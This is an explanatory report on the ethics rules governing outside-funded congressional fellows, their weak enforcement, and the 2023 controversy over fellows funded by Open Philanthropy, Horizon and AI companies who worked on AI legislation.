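# Ethics rules for outside-funded congressional fellows working on AI legislation

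## What do House and Senate rules require of a fellow paid by an outside group?

Congressional fellows join the staff of a member or committee of Congress for a limited time, usually a year or two, while someone other than the government pays them. Their funders include universities, scientific societies, foundations, non-profit groups and companies. Fellows have worked on energy, health and nuclear policy for decades, and more recently on artificial intelligence. Both the House and the Senate allow outside funding, on conditions meant to keep funders from gaining an advantage. People began to argue publicly about those conditions in 2023, when Politico reported that fellows paid with money from AI companies and from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, were working on AI policy.

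A fellow's daily work is much like any other aide's. Fellows write bills and floor speeches and stand in for the member at meetings with constituents and other offices, according to *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that also sponsors fellows. The member's office or committee where the fellow works, called the host office, directs the work. The sponsor, such as TechCongress, the Horizon Institute for Public Service or the American Association for the Advancement of Science, runs the fellowship and pays the fellow. Many sponsors depend on grants from a foundation or a company, here called an upstream funder. Most of the rules exist because the fellow takes instructions from one organisation and a salary from another.

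### Why private pay is banned, and why fellowships are an exception

Both chambers start from the principle that private parties may not pay for official work. The House wrote this into its rules on 2 March 1977, in what is now Rule 24. The *Rules of the House of Representatives* bar a member from keeping an "unofficial office account" or letting someone else keep one for the member's use. The commission that proposed the ban concluded that no company, businessman "or anyone else" could properly pay for House business, and it wanted a "wall" between official and unofficial money.

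A company could get round a ban on accounts alone by lending an office a worker instead of sending a cheque. The House Select Committee on Ethics addressed this in May 1977 in its Advisory Opinion No. 6, which the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) still treats as the controlling interpretation. The select committee saw "no logical distinction" between private gifts of services and private gifts of money, so under its reading a free policy adviser is a private subsidy.

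The same opinion allowed exceptions for services provided by federal, state and local agencies, and by internships, fellowships and similar programmes. These programmes must primarily be of educational benefit to the participant, rather than to the member or office, and must give no "undue advantage" to special interest groups. A fellow's outside salary is lawful in the House only because of this exception. If the fellow is really there to do the office's ordinary work, or if the placement gives a special interest an undue advantage, the salary is a subsidy that Rule 24 forbids.

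The educational condition can conflict with the reasons offices want fellows. One fellow quoted by POGO described the attraction as "a year's worth of free work from some very competent people". A placement can both teach the fellow a great deal and fill a gap in the staff, so someone has to judge whether it is "primarily" educational.

The Senate's equivalent is Rule 38, which the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026) summarises as "Senate work = Senate pays". The training lists educational fellowships among the exceptions, and the supervising senator decides whether a programme is primarily educational. A university stipend for a professor on sabbatical does not count as a private contribution to the office, provided the professor could have spent the sabbatical on other things and chose to work in the Senate.

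Fellows are one of several groups who work in Congress without being on its payroll, and the House Ethics Committee defines each of them:

- A fellow works temporarily in a House office as part of an established mid-career education programme, while the sponsoring employer continues the usual pay.
- An intern works there temporarily in pursuit of educational goals, and may be unpaid or receive support from a school or other sponsor.
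- A volunteer receives no pay from any source, must gain significant educational benefit, and may not replace paid staff.
- A detailee is an executive-branch employee on loan to a committee for up to a year.

The House definition of a fellow fits a company scientist on leave better than it fits someone whose only income is a stipend from a non-profit, but this seems to matter little in practice. The House committee applies the same conditions to interns and fellows, and one of its worked examples approves a "visiting fellow" who lives on a stipend from an educational programme. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics, in its quick reference guide for office administrators, includes both private-sector employees and recipients of outside fellowships in its definition.

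Politico named another legal basis for these placements, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies exchange staff for limited periods with state and local governments, universities and certain non-profits. The Act is a poor fit for members' offices. Its definition of a federal agency, in 5 U.S.C. 3371, lists executive agencies, courts and some of Congress's support bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The definition leaves room for similar legislative agencies but does not list members' offices or committees. Neither chamber's ethics committee cites the Act in its guidance on fellows. The closest material in the House manual is about detailees. It notes that federal law authorises executive-branch loans of staff to committees but has no comparable provision for members' personal offices. A fellow in a member's office on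 a non-profit's stipend therefore almost certainly depends on the educational exception.

### The House test: benefit to the sponsor

A House office should not give a fellow duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor or to anyone else affiliated with the fellow, including an employer. The only benefit the House Ethics Committee allows is broadening the fellow's own knowledge. An earlier version of the test, in the committee's letter to all members of 29 June 1990, covered only benefits to the sponsor.

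The manual illustrates the test with a scientist at a pharmaceutical company that runs a mid-career fellowship. She offers to work for the House Science Committee for a year while the company continues to pay her salary. The committee may accept, provided she does not work on legislation that "will directly benefit" the company. This restriction is narrower than the test's, which also covers indirect benefit. The example might allow her to work on a bill that increased research funding for the whole drug industry, even though the test would not. The House Ethics Committee does not reconcile the example with the test.

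It also does not explain what counts as a benefit to an organisation that sells nothing. The answer is fairly obvious for a drug company, but the passage of a bill may or may not count as a benefit to a foundation that wants Congress to regulate AI. One rule in the manual suggests that a benefit need not be financial. It says that a fellow who is a foreign national should not have duties that let the fellow influence American policy to the advantage of the home country. However, that rule applies only to foreign nationals, so it is a weak basis for settling the question.

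Other conditions limit the office's ties to the programme. An organisation unaffiliated with any congressional office should run the fellowship and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members and their staff may not raise or hand out money for programmes that place fellows in their own offices, though they may choose which fellows to take. Fellows are not House employees, so they may not use business cards or other material suggesting that they are.

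The House Ethics Committee states that paid fellows "must comply" with all the laws, rules and standards of conduct that apply to House employees, including the gift rule and the limits on payment for speeches and articles. Later in the same chapter, it concedes that, "technically", House rules cannot be enforced against people who are not House employees. Fellows paid by a sponsor fall outside the House's Code of Official Conduct's definition of an officer or employee, which covers only people whose pay the House's Chief Administrative Officer disburses. The code does treat consultants under contract as employees for several clauses, and fellows as employees for the clause on sexual relationships and unwelcome advances. It has no similar provision for fellows' conflicts of interest.

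The committee warns that a member may have to answer for what a fellow does in the member's name, and it recommends that offices get fellows to agree to act in a way that "reflects creditably on the House". A member can also break the ban on unofficial accounts by accepting outside help, as the committee concluded Newt Gingrich had done by using a volunteer in the 1990s.

### The Senate test: the funder's issues

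The Senate restricts fellows by subject matter. Under the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Senate Ethics Manual* (2003), which the committee still cites, a fellow whose pay or expenses come primarily from "a single company, individual or industry" may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. The wording dates to the committee's *Interpretative Ruling No. 444* (2002). The restriction applies whether the funder would gain or lose from the fellow's work, so someone paid by a solar company could not work even on abolishing solar tax credits.

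The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' current online guidance, *Conflicts of Interest*, describes a hypothetical fellow whose sponsor is interested in federal tax policy for small businesses. The committee says the fellow may not work on that policy. It adds that the restriction may keep a fellow out of some committees or offices altogether.

Senate fellows must also avoid anything that would look like a conflict of interest to an outsider, even if nobody acted improperly. This makes the Senate standard considerably harder to meet than the House test as written, because a critic does not have to show that the sponsor got anything.

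The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' current guidance, *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, also states the rule without the words "primarily" and "single". Under that version, if an outside entity funds the programme, the participant may not work on issues related to that entity's interests. The rule may therefore cover a fellow supported by a dozen unrelated donors, whom those two words might seem to exempt.

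The manual's passage on programmes run by an "umbrella entity" matters more for AI fellowships. Such an entity might be a foundation that administers fellowships with other people's money. When assessing conflicts of interest, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics "will look to each source of funds" behind the fellow's pay and expenses. If the umbrella entity contributes no money itself, its own interests do not determine whether there is a conflict. In every case, all the sources must be identified and considered. Under the Senate rules, a donor therefore cannot remove its interests from the analysis by paying through an intermediary.

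The test is not limited to businesses. The manual gives the example of a university professor whose fellowship money comes wholly or partly from a foundation, a government grant or a contractor. The funder's interests determine which matters she must stay out of. The committee says that most entities have identifiable legislative interests, though some do not, and it wants each fellowship judged on its facts. Read literally, the test would keep a fellow off AI legislation if the money came from a foundation with an interest in it. The manual does not define "interest", so it is difficult to know how broadly to read the term.

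The Senate places looser restrictions on fellows who are federal employees, reasoning that they are already paid with public money to serve the public. A naval officer, for example, may work on matters of general interest to the Navy, but not on issues that could particularly benefit her or her position. In discussing such cases, the committee says that the supervising senator initially decides what a fellow may work on and must keep watching for conflicts. The committee will not normally override the senator's judgment unless there is an actual conflict.

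Senators face a fundraising limit much like the House one. They may not solicit money for fellowship programmes or receive reports on who contributes to a programme set up by them or on their behalf.

### What the Senate makes fellows and supervisors file

The House leaves the enforcement problem open, but the Senate addresses it with a written agreement. Under Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual*, an office may not use an outsider's full-time services for more than 90 days in a calendar year unless that person agrees in writing to follow the Senate Code of Official Conduct. Under the code, the fellow then counts as a Senate employee earning whatever the outside source pays.

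The document is Form 41.4, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Agreement to Comply with the Senate Code of Official Conduct*. "Full-time" has its common-sense meaning, so someone who works half an hour a day less than regular staff, or who has a second job at night, still counts. Because days are counted by calendar year, a fellow who starts in mid-October might not reach the threshold until the following spring, but the committee tells offices to file the form for anyone they expect to exceed it. Under the manual, the basic conflict rules apply even before the form is filed, and they cover every fellow, intern and volunteer, "whether for one day or one year".

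Form 41.6, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), applies when a person has worked at least eight hours a week in more than four weeks of a calendar year and is paid for that work by a source other than the US government. The supervising senator or officer reports the amount or rate of pay and the name and address of the "sponsoring service or organization". The first report is due within a week of the four-week mark, and further reports are due at the end of each quarter and when the fellow leaves. Both forms are open to the public.

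Form 41.6 has no separate line for the sponsor's own donors. A supervisor can name a non-profit on the form without disclosing which foundation or company supplied the money, even though the ethics manual makes that information part of the conflict analysis. Some offices do not even name the sponsor. POGO reviewed the Senate's files in 2016 and found that about 27 per cent of the forms lacked the source of pay.

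A third filing is a report disclosing the fellow's personal finances. In 2026 a fellow must file one if paid at an annual rate of $151,661 or more, according to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics. Outside pay and any Senate salary count together, and the rule applies to people who work in the Senate for more than 60 days. The threshold is 120 per cent of the base pay for GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. The requirement probably applies to few fellows, since POGO found that most earned far less than permanent staff.

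The House has no equivalent of Forms 41.4 and 41.6. POGO found no House rule requiring fellows or their supervisors to report who pays them, and no forms on file with the House clerk. The House Ethics Committee's 2022 guidance on fellows does not add such a requirement.

### Whether fellows may lobby for their sponsors

The common summary that fellows may not lobby for their sponsor or advocate its positions conflates several restrictions that come from different sources and differ in force. Neither ethics committee describes the rules that way in its guidance on fellows.

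House and Senate rules govern what work a fellow may do. A Senate fellow should not handle the sponsor's issue, which is stricter than a ban on advocacy. The House rule is looser in one respect, because a fellow may work in the sponsor's field if the work brings the sponsor no benefit. Neither rule stops the sponsor from making its case as other outside groups do. Outside groups may send a Senate office research, memoranda and even draft bill text, as long as the office does not direct them to do Senate work.

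Criminal law restricts representing others before the federal government. According to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics, 18 U.S.C. 203 forbids Senate members and staff to seek or accept outside pay for representing someone before a federal agency, court or officer in a matter where the United States has an interest. Section 205 forbids officers and employees to act as anyone's agent or attorney before the government in such matters, paid or unpaid, except as part of their official duties. The House Ethics Committee applies both sections to paid interns and fellows. These laws would matter to a fellow who argued the sponsor's case to a regulator. The conflict tests, instead, govern a fellow who drafts a bill on the host office's instructions that the sponsor happens to like.

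After the fellowship ends, a fellow who has served the Senate full-time for more than 90 days is subject to its one-year limits on lobbying the former office. According to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics, the ban applies to most staff only if they become lobbyists or go to work for an organisation that has lobbyists. It covers communications meant to influence official action, but not behind-the-scenes work.

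Any broader promise, such as one that a fellow will never press the sponsor's views on colleagues, is a policy of the sponsor or host office. Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory that has placed some two dozen fellows, told POGO that its fellows give "unbiased technical assistance" and never work on programmes or issues that affect the labs. Congress has no rule for enforcing the parts of such promises that go beyond House and Senate rules.

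The two chambers' requirements compare as follows.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict test | No duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, employer or another affiliate | No work on issues related to the funder's interest, and no appearance of a conflict |
| Disclosure duty | No report of a fellow's outside pay or its source | Form 41.6 after four weeks at eight hours or more; Form 41.4 after 90 days full-time; financial disclosure at $151,661 or more in 2026 |
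| Who monitors | The member, with advice from the House Ethics Committee | The supervising senator, with advice from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics |
| Must upstream funders be named? | No stated requirement | Yes, when assessing conflicts; Form 41.6 has no separate line for them |

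## How well have these rules been followed and enforced?

Senate offices have often ignored the filing rules for fellows, and the House keeps no records that would show how its own offices behave. Most of the public evidence comes from POGO, which has reviewed the Senate's paper files twice. POGO wants stricter rules, and two fellows it sponsored were working for House committees when it published its second review.

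### Blank lines on Senate forms

For its 2016 investigation, POGO examined all 2,014 forms on fellows that the Senate Office of Public Records held on 22 April that year. The forms dated back to 1988 and included fellows' agreements (Form 41.4) and supervisors' reports on pay (Form 41.6). About 27 per cent lacked the source of the fellow's pay, and about 24 per cent lacked the amount.

POGO's 2018 follow-up, *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, covered another 630 forms, most from 2016 to 2018. Of the 442 that were reports on pay, about 14 per cent lacked the source and about 14 per cent lacked the amount.

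The follow-up also gave lower figures for the older forms, about 16 per cent without a source and 17 per cent without an amount. POGO did not explain the change. The most likely reason is that the original percentages covered all 2,014 forms, while the later ones covered only what POGO called "report forms". If the older files had the same mix of forms as the newer ones, both source figures could be right only if about half of the older agreements lacked a source, which is possible.

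How much the Senate seems to have improved depends on which earlier figure is used. A fall from 27 to 14 per cent would be a large improvement, but a fall from 16 to 14 per cent would be hardly any. The second comparison is probably fairer, since both of its figures seem to describe reports on pay, and POGO called the results similar.

Some offices made the opposite mistake and filed forms they did not need. Senator Herb Kohl's office listed Kohl as the source of pay for four "fellows", at least two of whom appear to have been ordinary staff. More than 60 forms listed an executive-branch agency as the payer, although officials on loan from agencies are supposed to file a different form, which is not public. These errors look more like confusion than concealment. POGO found no direct mention of the reporting rule in the Senate's ethics training documents, though the ethics committee's staff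 said training on the manual would cover it.

### Fellows with no forms at all

The percentages above include only filed forms. To look for missing forms, POGO compared the Senate's files with lists of former fellows that some sponsors publish.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) helps to place its own fellows and those whom its partner societies choose and pay. Its directory listed 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018. POGO found at least one of the two required forms for 42 per cent of those fellows, and both forms for only 30 per cent. The American Political Science Association (APSA) had 89 Senate placements between 2010 and 2018, of which 37 per cent had at least one form on file and 26 per cent had both. The most recent AAAS group did better, with both forms on file for half of the 26 Senate fellows of 2017–18.

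POGO had earlier checked IEEE-USA, the American arm of a professional society for electrical and electronics engineers, and found an even worse record, with no paperwork on file for 76 per cent of its Senate fellows. That figure is a less reliable measure of recent behaviour, because the society's list of fellows goes back to 1974 and the oldest forms POGO found are from 1988.

Compliance could also lapse within a single office. Senator Ron Wyden's office filed 82 forms from 1997 to 2000 and none from 2001 to 2011, even though an IEEE-USA fellow later described working there in 2009. POGO suggested that high staff turnover may partly explain the lapse, since staff who know the rule leave.

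The alumni checks are good evidence that many offices did not do the paperwork. Some of the gaps have innocent explanations. A fellow who left after a few weeks would not have needed to file, and the Senate may have lost or misfiled some forms. However, most fellowships last about a year, long enough to trigger both requirements, so these explanations seem unlikely to account for more than half of the AAAS fellows.

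Missing forms are not evidence that a fellow had a conflict of interest, and a fellow who filed every form may still have spent the year on the sponsor's issues. The public rarely learns which bills a fellow worked on, so POGO had to look for conflicts elsewhere, such as in Senate speeches and fellows' own accounts of their work.

### The American Nuclear Society's fellow

One of POGO's cases concerns Benjamin Reinke, a fellow with the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. His fellowship records showed $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society, a scientific organisation with about 11,000 members that also lobbies for nuclear power. In April 2016 the Senate passed the Energy Policy Modernization Act, a bill so broad that 516 organisations reported lobbying on it that year. Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked several aides by name, including Reinke, for working "day and night" on it.

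The society had a clear interest in the bill. It had lobbied on a separate proposal, the Nuclear Energy Innovation Capabilities Act, which became an amendment and supplied many of the bill's nuclear provisions. The bill would have allowed the Secretary of Energy to partner with companies to build prototype reactors, and national laboratories to host tests of privately funded ones. The society's own policy positions were similar to these provisions. It endorsed the bill after the Senate approved a nuclear amendment. The House and Senate never agreed on a final version, so the bill did not become law.

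Nobody outside the committee knows which sections Reinke worked on. In a post on the society's blog early in the fellowship, he wrote that he hoped to contribute on "multiple nuclear policies", from advanced reactors to used fuel, and that he had already worked on the bill and some of its amendments. The post makes it hard to believe he avoided the nuclear provisions altogether, but it does not prove that he wrote any of them.

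POGO concluded that the arrangement appeared to violate Senate ethics rules, but it did not accuse the society of deliberately using its fellow to shape the bill. The society replied that it has an "arms-length relationship" with its fellows and complies with all relevant ethics laws and regulations. Reinke did not respond to POGO and later joined the committee's staff.

Even if the society kept its distance from Reinke and never spoke to him about the bill, working on reactor policy would still have been a problem for him under the Senate's test. A complaint under the House test would be harder to prove, because the bill's likely benefits would have gone mostly to the society's members.

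Senators also thanked two fellows from national laboratories for their work on the same bill. Sandia was paying one of them $124,000 a year, and the other reported $90,868 from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Battelle, the contractor that runs Pacific Northwest, had lobbied on every section of the bill. POGO could not determine whether either fellow worked on the parts that affected the laboratories. Outsiders therefore cannot check Sandia's promise that its fellows never work on such issues.

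There is better evidence about the work of Robert Bartolo, an IEEE-USA fellow in Senator Bob Casey's office in 2014–15. In his final report to IEEE-USA, Bartolo described trying to get parts of a clean-vehicle bill into a highway bill. The clean-vehicle bill promoted charging and refuelling stations along interstate highways, where IEEE-USA had also recommended chargers. POGO found no Senate forms for the fellowship. Casey's office said it barred fellows from outside government from working on any issue that could conflict with their organisation's interests, which seems inconsistent with Bartolo's account.

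In these cases, senators' offices gave fellows work close to their sponsors' interests, or at least allowed it to appear that they had. The cases cannot show how common the problem is, because POGO selected them from the few fellowships with public evidence about the fellow's work.

### When the sponsor's money comes from someone else

The Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies (APAICS), which promotes Asian Pacific American political representation, sent four fellows to Congress in 2017 and 2018. Their reports correctly named APAICS as the source of their pay. According to APAICS's website, the programme's sponsors included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo, American Airlines, Pepsi and the American Petroleum Institute.

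Nothing in those reports suggested that an oil industry group had helped pay for the fellowships. The filers had broken no disclosure rule, because Congress does not require fellowship programmes to disclose their funding sources. POGO did not know whether the companies had any contact with the fellows or any stake in their work, so the case is evidence only of a gap in disclosure.

Some forms name the wrong organisation. One IEEE-USA fellow in Senator Jon Tester's office listed AAAS, which had only helped to arrange the placement. A fellow in Senator Harry Reid's office in the late 1990s listed the University of California's governing board, although Reid later said the fellow had come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory that the university managed. Anyone checking either fellow for conflicts would have started with the wrong organisation's interests.

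### The House

POGO could not repeat any of this work in the House because there were no forms to compare with AAAS's directory, which lists 106 House fellows between 2008 and 2018. The total number of fellows is also a guess. POGO investigator Lydia Dennett put it at "likely hundreds" a year across both chambers, in an article that POGO quoted in *Congress Needs More Transparency to Reduce Industry Influence*.

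The little the public knows about House fellows comes from sponsors and the fellows themselves. Matthew Allen, a Sandia fellow with the House Committee on Homeland Security, wrote in a 2009 report on the experience that one reason Sandia sends people to Congress is to have an employee who can "translate the political landscape into opportunities for the lab". This may not break the House rule, but it suggests that a sponsor can benefit from a fellowship even if the fellow never works on a bill that affects the sponsor.

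### Who answers for a violation

The House has enforced the ban on unofficial office accounts against members who relied on volunteers and outside advisers. Besides the finding against Newt Gingrich over a volunteer, the House Ethics Committee describes several other cases from the 1990s:

- In 1995–96 the committee found that a member's "informal advisor" did not meet its guidelines, even though the office had tried to keep the volunteer's activities proper, because the work was not part of a clearly defined educational programme. It told the member to prevent a recurrence.
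- In 1997–98 it found substantial evidence that a political action committee's paid consultant had helped develop Gingrich's legislative agenda at Gingrich's request. It dismissed the charge because the conduct was about five years old and there was no sign that it was continuing.
- In another Gingrich matter from those years, an outside organisation's employee had regularly advised Gingrich on urban policy. Investigators said this could create the appearance of mixing official and unofficial resources, but brought no charge because it had stopped before the committee reproved Gingrich over similar matters.
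- In 1999–2000 a member admitted using a former chief of staff to manage the official schedule for 18 months after she had resigned. She had even arranged meetings for her own clients. The committee called this a significant violation.

None of these people was a sponsored fellow, but in the scheduling case the committee cited the rule against giving fellows duties that benefit their sponsors. It also warned that someone who offers free services "may have his or her own agenda". In each case the committee examined the member's conduct rather than the outsider's, and it would presumably do the same if a member let a fellow work for a sponsor's benefit.

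The committee still takes this approach. In its *Statement of Alleged Violations* (2026), a House ethics panel charged Representative Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick with accepting unpaid official work from a volunteer in 2022. The volunteer had handled media requests, reviewed legislative language and helped produce official mailings, and received a 20 per cent commission from a company that the office paid for the mailings. The charges over the volunteer were 2 of 27 counts in a case mainly about campaign finance. In March 2026 another panel found both counts proven, according to the committee leaders' *Statement of the Chairman and Ranking Member of the Committee on Ethics* (2026). She resigned on 21 April, which ended the committee's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Congressional Conduct's *OCC Referral Regarding Representative Cherfilus-McCormick* (2025).

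No comparable case over a sponsored fellow appears in POGO's investigations or in the House manual's list of cases. In the Senate, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that offices follow the rules. *The Congressional Ethics Enforcement Gap* (Campaign Legal Center, 2024) reports that the Senate ethics committee sanctioned no senators in the decade to 2024, despite hundreds of complaints. The Campaign Legal Center also found that the committee did not publish reports or acknowledge investigations in cases similar to ones that House investigators had made public, so it could have investigated a fellowship without anyone outside knowing.

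### Proposals and their fate

POGO's main proposal is to make House offices report who pays each fellow and how much, as Senate offices do. POGO and five other groups, including the National Taxpayers Union and the Rutherford Institute, urged this in a November letter to House members, *Congress* (2016). They pointed out that the House already required members and staff to disclose negotiations for private-sector jobs and trips paid for by outsiders.

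POGO also wanted both chambers to put the forms online. It proposed that the Senate hold regular training and that its ethics committee check on offices that report no fellows for years. Those checks would address the largest gap POGO found, missing forms, which are harder to notice than incomplete ones. Members, the House Rules Committee and the Senate's ethics committee either declined to comment or did not reply in time when Federal News Network covered the findings in *POGO reviews fellowship program, makes recommendations* (2016).

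During the pandemic, POGO again called for House disclosure and online forms, in testimony to a House select committee on modernising Congress. In that testimony, *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, policy analyst Tim Stretton also asked for a one-year ban on former House fellows lobbying the offices they had served, and for sponsors to disclose more about their fellows. He urged more money for congressional staff so that offices would depend less on outsiders.

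The House has not adopted the disclosure proposal. In August 2026 the House Ethics Committee's manual still did not require reporting of a fellow's outside pay. The committee considered changing its own rules that November, but the aim was to speed up investigations of sexual misconduct, according to CBS News (*House Ethics Committee aims to speed up sexual misconduct investigations*, 2026).

The Senate may have improved its training slightly. Its ethics committee's 2026 course covers educational fellowships as an exception to the ban on private pay, although POGO's complaint was about the duty to file. When Stretton testified, people still had to go to the records office in person to read the Senate's forms, and pandemic restrictions had made that harder. It is unclear whether the Senate has since put the forms online.

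## What did Politico report about AI fellows in 2023, and did it show a breach of the rules?

POGO's cases involved nuclear power, clean vehicles and national laboratories. The argument extended to AI on 13 October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article described a new group of fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded through a little-known non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A second article, in December, covered fellows paid partly by AI companies.

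Neither article showed that a particular fellow had broken a rule. Together they showed that fellows paid by funders with a strong interest in AI policy were working on AI in Senate offices, which a strict reading of the Senate's rules does not allow.

### Horizon and Open Philanthropy

Horizon began as a programme of Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a fellowship in technology policy, especially AI and biosecurity. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the project, explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate it because he had no legal entity for it and had never run a non-profit. Horizon became a separate organisation in 2022 and spent $2.66 million in its first year.

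The "nearly $3 million" Politico reported was a grant of $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows, according to Open Philanthropy. Thirteen of them worked outside Congress, ten at think tanks and three at federal agencies. Of the two in the Senate, one joined a Commerce subcommittee on space and science, and the other supported Senator Martin Heinrich's technology portfolio and the Senate AI Caucus, as Open Philanthropy announced at the time.

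By October 2023, Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow, although Young's worked on biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had recently proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Politico also found current or former fellows at the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

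Open Philanthropy had ties to two companies that such a law would affect. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software firm, Asana. Moskovitz also joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Politico did not mention that Open Philanthropy had named Muehlhauser as the fellowship's programme officer in 2021.

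### Whether the programme selected for beliefs

Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that neither group screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Politico had found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, that said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in how technology might affect the distant future. The document also said that "ideological diversity" was valued and that applicants need not hold any particular worldview. Politico reported that the wording about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page.

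Open Philanthropy's public calls for applicants are better evidence than the document. For the first cohort, Open Philanthropy wanted "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", as well as relevant expertise and an aptitude for policy work. (Longtermists give great moral weight to effects on the distant future.) The funder also asked applicants on the form how their plans fitted its goals. Open Philanthropy (2022) again listed alignment with its priorities as a criterion in the call for the second cohort. Those placements were due to start in 2023, so the call probably covered many of the fellows in Politico's article.

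Horizon chose its early fellows partly because they agreed with the funder about what mattered, so its denial was at best incomplete, though it may have been accurate about Horizon's practice by late 2023. An applicant could share the funder's priorities without expecting AI to cause a catastrophe, and the first cohort included people who had worked on bias and algorithmic fairness.

### The charges and the replies

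Tim Stretton of POGO told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, which is close to the Senate's rule. He went further and said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". But Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker, and its links to the industry were grants, one donor's investment and personal relationships.

Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the group, its funders or its grantees. He said that the OpenAI grant had bought no equity and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

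Zwetsloot said that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. That policy could stop a donor with a particular bill in mind, but not one who wanted more people in government who shared the donor's general priorities. Open Philanthropy had launched the fellowship to "help grow the community" working on US policy and its own longtermist causes.

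David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, and he compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a friendly foundation. "Mask" is too strong for the first cohort, since Open Philanthropy had published the grant, the fellows' names and their host offices. Later funding was less open. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's money came from it. Some retellings made the story sound more sinister. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", a phrase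 Politico had not used.

Other critics objected to the ideas they thought the fellows would bring. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and so help smaller ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing. The ethics rules do not settle this dispute over AI policy, because a fellow can give a senator bad advice without having a conflict of interest.

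Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Some effective altruists called the article unfair on the movement's online forum. One commenter argued that Politico held the critics to a lower standard than the people they criticised. Another pointed out that the movement had answered Venkatasubramanian's questions about the likelihood of a catastrophe at length, but the article included none of those answers. One participant, however, thought it reasonable to worry about the investments, the board seat and the marriage. The complaints have some merit as criticism of the article's treatment of AI risk, but they don't resolve the conflict-of-interest question.

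The host offices mostly replied that members make their own decisions. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said that the biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". Rounds's office did not respond. Young's reply is relevant to the rules because it concerns what the fellow worked on. Heinrich's is less relevant because a closely supervised fellow can still be working on the funder's issue.

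### What the Horizon fellows worked on

Politico wrote that the fellows appeared to be taking "direct roles in writing AI bills". It relied partly on an Open Philanthropy page that listed "drafting legislation" among a congressional fellow's activities. But Open Philanthropy had written that page to attract the first applicants, before any fellow had started, and the list would fit almost any legislative aide's job. Politico also had photographs of two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI that September. The photographs are evidence that the two were involved in AI policy, but not that they wrote anything.

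Nobody has established which bills, if any, these fellows drafted. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

The evidence that some fellows worked on AI is much clearer. Heinrich's first fellow supported the AI Caucus, and a House Science Committee spokesperson said that the committee's fellow helped to "advance our priorities on AI". The Senate's restriction covers the funder's issues as a whole, so a fellow could break it without drafting anything.

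### The AAAS fellows and the AI companies

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 3 December 2023) reported on six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in the Senate. They worked for Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly and the Banking Committee. AAAS said that roughly 35 per cent of the money came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The rest came from foundations, non-profits and individuals, and included $150,000 of what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds" from Horizon.

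The idea for the programme came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies in question, to ask for money. He also gave a small amount himself. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and OpenAI said he had not acted on its behalf.

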